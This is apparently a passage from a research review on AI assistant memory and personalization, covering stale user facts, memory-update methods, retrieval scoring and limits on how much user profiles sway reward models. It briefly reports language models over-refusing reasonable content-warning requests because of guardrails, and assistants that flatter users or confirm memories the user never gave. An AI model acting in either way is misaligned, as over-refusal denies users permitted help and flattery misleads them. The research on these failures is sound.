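People often reveal a change in their circumstances only indirectly. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who cycles to work and later mentions a broken leg. An assistant planning the user's commute should rule out cycling for now. The best existing model in the study, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled 55.2% of such tests correctly. When the old and new statements concerned the same fact, such as where the user lives, it identified the change 92% of the time if asked directly, but if the question assumed that the old fact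 was still true, it rejected that assumption only 30% of the time.

A memory system can fail in the same way even when it has the new information. LightMem, one of the systems in the study, usually found the old entry when it stored a new one, but it flagged only 3.3% of those old entries for an update. Chao and colleagues built a system that, as soon as new information arrives, decides which old entries are still valid. It scored 68.0% with GPT-4o-mini, compared with 8.7% for GPT-4o-mini alone.

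Searching a history by topic can make the problem worse, because an abandoned preference is on the same topic as its replacement. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Retrieval for Changing Preferences*, instead value a past message by how much it raises the probability of the right answer:

value = log P(answer | question, message) − log P(answer | question).

If a message raises the probability of the right answer from 0.2 to 0.6, its value is log 3 ≈ 1.1. An outdated message that lowers the probability from 0.2 to 0.1 has a value of about −0.7. The right answer is unknown in real use, so the method trains a model to recognize valuable messages. With this method, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 84.9% on four memory tests, compared with 65.6% for the best existing memory system.

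General wishes about how an AI should behave may last for years, as they did for most PRISM-X participants, so they don't need frequent updating. But facts about someone's health, home or current project need a date and perhaps an expiry. Guo and colleagues let inferred interests expire but not explicit wishes, which respects the user's decision but leaves the user responsible for remembering it.

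### What no description should change

One way to limit a description's influence is to use a second score, s, computed without it. The system discards any answer with an s below some minimum, then picks the remaining answer with the highest personalized score. No wording in the description can make the system select a discarded answer. Adding the two scores would limit the description's influence less, because a high enough personalized score could outweigh a low s.

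Researchers have proposed several such limits. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest withholding the profile, or summarizing it differently, when a question calls for factual correction. Guo and colleagues apply the same integrity checks to interests that users type in and interests that the system infers. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* recommends that in political discussions a model recognize the user's views but also introduce others where appropriate. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* warns that predicting someone will like a personalized answer is not the same as having their consent to collect or keep their information, so privacy rules have to apply separately from the score.

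But these limits can also block reasonable requests, such as asking to avoid a distressing subject. Zhou and colleagues started with 128 content warnings that people might want to add to a film profile, but tested only 75 because language models often misread or rejected the others, which the researchers blame on the models' safety guardrails.

Somebody also has to decide what s measures. If s comes from a pooled model of what people like, it will reintroduce the majority's taste as a minimum standard for everyone. That is a good reason to restrict s to matters such as factual accuracy and serious harm, and to leave tone, length and format to the user. A check on facts alone would still miss some flattery. *OP-Bench* (2026), a test of excessive personalization, also covers assistants that confirm memories the user never gave them or defer to exaggerated claims about values.

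Withholding the profile has a drawback too, because a doctor and a layperson may need different corrections of the same medical error. Ideally, the system would keep the user's occupation and drop their opinions. It would also have to recognize when a correction is needed, which is hardest on contested questions.

Some reward models unintentionally fail to follow certain descriptions fully. For example, the model from Pitis and colleagues only partly followed an instruction to favour poor answers. This would offer some protection against descriptions of harmful preferences, but it isn't dependable, because training models to follow descriptions better could remove it entirely.
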